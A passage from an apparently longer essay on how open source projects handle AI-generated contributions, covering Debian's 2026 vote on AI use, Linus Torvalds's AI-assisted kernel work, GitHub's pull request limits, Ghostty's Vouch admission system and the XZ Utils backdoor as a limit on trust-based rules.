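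Debian is a free operating system whose volunteers package thousands of other projects' programs so that they work together. Its developers voted on the AI question in August 2026. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) records eight proposals, plus "none of the above". The table shows how many voters ranked each proposal above or below that last option.

| Proposal | AI use in Debian's own work | Disclosure | Above–below "none" |
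|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ban | Forbidden | – | 144–257 |
| 2. Allow with conditions | Allowed | Expected for significant use | 267–139 |
| 3. Reject as far as practical | Discouraged, and forbidden in messages | Compulsory | 176–230 |
| 4. Accept for Debian work | Allowed | Expected | 259–146 |
| 5. Responsible use | Allowed | Encouraged | 281–126 |
| 6. Cautious approach | Discouraged | Encouraged | 276–133 |
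| 7. Created by humans | Generated output forbidden, other help allowed | – | 213–192 |
| 8. Avoid because of the climate | Discouraged | Appreciated | 225–176 |

The ban's supporters, led by Matthias Geiger, had a strong copyright argument. Debian rejects human work if its license is unclear, and they saw no reason to exempt LLM output. They also warned that newcomers who depend on LLMs don't learn how Debian works, so they can't later replace a developer who burns out. But the ban covered only work done for Debian itself. The programs Debian packages could still contain AI-generated code, so users would have received code with the same unclear copyright anyway.

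In rival proposal number 4, Pierre-Elliott Bécue raised the main objection, that people already use these tools and a ban would be counterproductive and impossible to enforce. Geiger conceded that enforcement could be difficult and relied on developers' good faith. Relying on good faith is more reasonable at Debian than at ESLint, because Debian's developers know one another better than ESLint's maintainers know a stranger with a new account. Even so, if only honest people obeyed a ban, Debian would lose their AI-assisted work but still receive such work from people who lie about using the tools.

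Debian (2026) counted 425 votes, from about 41% of its 1,045 developers. Voters ranked the proposals, and Debian compared them two at a time. Number 5, "Responsible use", beat every other proposal. It beat the ban by 287 to 115, and the closest result was against number 2, which it beat by 203 to 148. The ban needed three votes in favor for each one against because it would have changed the Social Contract, Debian's founding promise to its users, but it didn't get even a simple majority.

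Developers agreed less than those margins suggest. Number 7 would have kept generated text and code out of Debian's own work, and more voters ranked it above "none of the above" than below it. Voters preferred the winner to number 7 by 251 to 139, but a good many developers apparently wanted some kind of limit.

Debian's winning resolution gives no separate reason for leaving disclosure voluntary, but the choice follows from its main principle, that all work has to meet the same standards whatever tools produced it. Under that principle, a reviewer has nothing different to do after learning that an AI helped. Tobias Frost made this explicit in proposal 6, which described disclosure as a courtesy to people who would rather avoid AI-generated content. Only proposal 3 made disclosure compulsory without exception. It failed, but voters may have objected to its request that everyone avoid LLMs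 rather than to compulsory disclosure.

A newcomer to Debian therefore doesn't have to say whether they used AI, but they must understand, review and test whatever they send, and discuss mass changes with the project first. They also can't give an outside AI service confidential material, such as details of an unpublished security flaw, without explicit permission. A newcomer usually needs an established developer, called a sponsor, to upload a package for them. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* points out that sponsors still have only the code to judge by, and that Debian has added no new check. The resolution doesn't help sponsors if generated packages arrive faster than they can read them.

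### The case for accepting AI contributions

Torvalds thinks a project should care whether contributors know what they are doing, whatever tools they use. His own recent work supports this view. In October he published changes to how the kernel reads files, made with Claude Code under his direction. In his test, the combined speed of eight threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) reading one file rose from about 10 million reads per second to 30 million. The test was narrow, and he ran it on his laptop with some security protections switched off. But if the gain holds up in ordinary use, refusing the code because it was made with AI would only leave Linux slower.

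He also used LLMs on a bug report about code too obscure for him to follow. Tests confirmed the bug and turned up three more, all of them from 2013 and undetected for 13 years.

AI also lets people contribute in programming languages they don't know well. Torvalds likes to use it for things he is bad at, such as writing Java for his guitar pedal project, according to *Линус Торвальдс отменил обязательную маркировку ИИ-кода в Linux* (2026), a Russian news report. An experienced C programmer who found a bug in a Java program could once do little more than report it. Now they can send a fix, and their knowledge of how programs go wrong still helps even if they have to look up the syntax.

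However, someone who needs AI because they don't know the language is also less likely to notice the AI's mistakes. Mistakes in Torvalds's guitar pedal project affect only him. He has also done work that a newcomer to his AI tool hasn't. He said it took about six months to set up the tool so that it stopped giving bad answers, and he ends each session with a long cleanup.

It's hard to dispute that good code is good whatever wrote it, but a reviewer has to read the code to judge it. The Linux kernel's developers are trying to reduce that work. Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) reports that they run several leading models on each patch, partly so that comparing the results can expose false problems in any one model's review. This should catch more bugs before a person looks at the patch, but someone still has to decide whether the kernel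 needs the change.

At the Prague meeting, Torvalds blamed the kernel's trouble on patches from people who know neither the kernel nor their tools. He advised maintainers to give these patches low priority and said it was time to make contributing harder for newcomers. Version 7.3 had nearly 800 of them. A project can make contributing harder without any rule about AI by limiting who may send changes, or how many.

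### GitHub's limits

In February 2026, GitHub began letting projects turn pull requests off altogether or accept them only from collaborators, meaning people with permission to change the project's code (GitHub, 2026). Turning them off removes the whole pull request page from view, including old pull requests. If a project restricts them to collaborators, newcomers can still read and comment on pull requests but can't open one.

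In June, GitHub (2026) added a milder control that caps how many pull requests a person without write access can have open at once. Someone at the limit has to wait for a decision or withdraw a pull request before sending another. Drafts don't count toward the limit, but pull requests opened by a person's AI agent do. Maintainers can exempt people they trust. That month, GitHub (2026) also let projects restrict new issues to collaborators. Since August, an organization has been able to set one pull request limit for all its projects (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

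Suppose a project limits each contributor to two open pull requests, and someone's agent prepares 40 fixes overnight. Reviewing all 40 at half an hour each would take 20 hours, but the contributor can open only two, so the maintainers have an hour of work waiting. If they close both after a glance, the contributor can open two more. The limit therefore controls how many pull requests one person can have open at a time, and the total depends on how quickly the maintainers respond.

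The limit does much less to stop large numbers of people who send one pull request each. In Raskin and colleagues' study of slop, the typical sender had only one flagged pull request, so a limit of two wouldn't have stopped them. It also doesn't affect an honest newcomer with one bug fix, which makes it one of the gentlest rules a project can adopt.

In GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a tool for installing software, says that enthusiastic users used to send many pull requests that needed nearly identical review. He says the limit lets Homebrew keep accepting outside work at a pace it can manage. This is weak evidence, because GitHub chose to publish the endorsement and gave no figures for how review queues changed. GitHub also plans to automatically exempt people from the limit if they have an older account or an earlier merged pull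 request. It is still looking for a way to catch people who send pull requests to hundreds of projects at once, which a limit within one project can't do.

Restricting issues to collaborators is much harsher. A user who finds a bug can't report it in the usual place, so the project may save time on bad reports but lose good ones too. This would be a strange choice for ESLint, because its routine work starts with users who notice a rule behaving incorrectly.

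### Vouch

Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, designed Vouch so that someone a project already trusts has to admit each new contributor. On the tool's project page, he presents it as a replacement for the effort that used to keep out most unqualified people (mitchellh, *Vouch*).

Ghostty's guide requires newcomers to open a discussion and briefly explain, in text written without AI, what they want to change and why. If a maintainer replies "!vouch", the newcomer can send pull requests from then on. A bot closes pull requests from anyone who skips this step. People who contributed before Ghostty adopted Vouch have to ask as well.

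Ghostty accepts AI-generated code if the contributor can explain it without AI's help, and suggests that contributors question an agent about the code until they understand it. A Vouch request works much like a request in Rust's mentoring channel, but Ghostty also requires one from newcomers who don't use AI. Someone could still have an LLM write the request and then reword it. Vouch only makes them spend some time first and lets a maintainer refuse.

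Maintainers can also "denounce" people who repeatedly break the rules or send poor work. Their names go on a public list, and bots close whatever they send to Ghostty afterward. Other projects can import Ghostty's lists of trusted and denounced people. This saves work but also spreads mistakes. If ten other projects import the list of denounced people and a Ghostty maintainer wrongly denounces someone for AI slop, that person could lose access to all eleven projects, though only Ghostty has looked at the work. By contrast, ESLint's "AI monitors" could only ask Zakas not to pay someone.

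### What trusted accounts can do

Vouch and GitHub's exemptions are both based on the assumption that people who have behaved well will continue to do so. The best-known counterexample is XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test computer had become slightly slow, and traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ that would have let an attacker run commands on affected machines. Someone using the name Jia Tan had made useful contributions for about two years and become one of the project's maintainers before adding it.

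Access limits wouldn't have stopped Jia Tan. Any project using Vouch would have admitted an account with Jia Tan's record, and the attacker was patient enough to wait for an answer. GitHub's limit doesn't apply to people with write access. AI may make such an attack easier to prepare, since an attacker can now build a record of good fixes with far less work.

The objection is a good reason not to treat admission as proof of honesty, but it doesn't make the limits useless. Vouch controls whose pull requests stay open, and a maintainer still has to review and merge them. Jia Tan had much more access than that and could publish new versions of XZ. A project can vouch for hundreds of people but let only a few publish releases, with a second person checking each release.

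Shared lists carry more risk because an attacker could earn trust at a small project with lenient maintainers, then use that trust to get into a larger one that imports the list. The larger project would be safer importing only the names of people to watch and deciding for itself whom to admit.

Fewer bad submissions might make an attack like the one on XZ less likely, because a maintainer with a shorter queue has less reason to hand control to a stranger who offers help. Before Jia Tan became a maintainer of XZ, several accounts had pressed the volunteer who ran the project almost alone to accept help.

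When the mapping project GRASS turned on GitHub's limit on open pull requests per user, Choinière left the list of exemptions empty, partly so that the limit would still apply if somebody hijacked a close collaborator's account (*GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, 2026). This would prevent a flood of pull requests from that account, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from hiding a backdoor in a single pull request.
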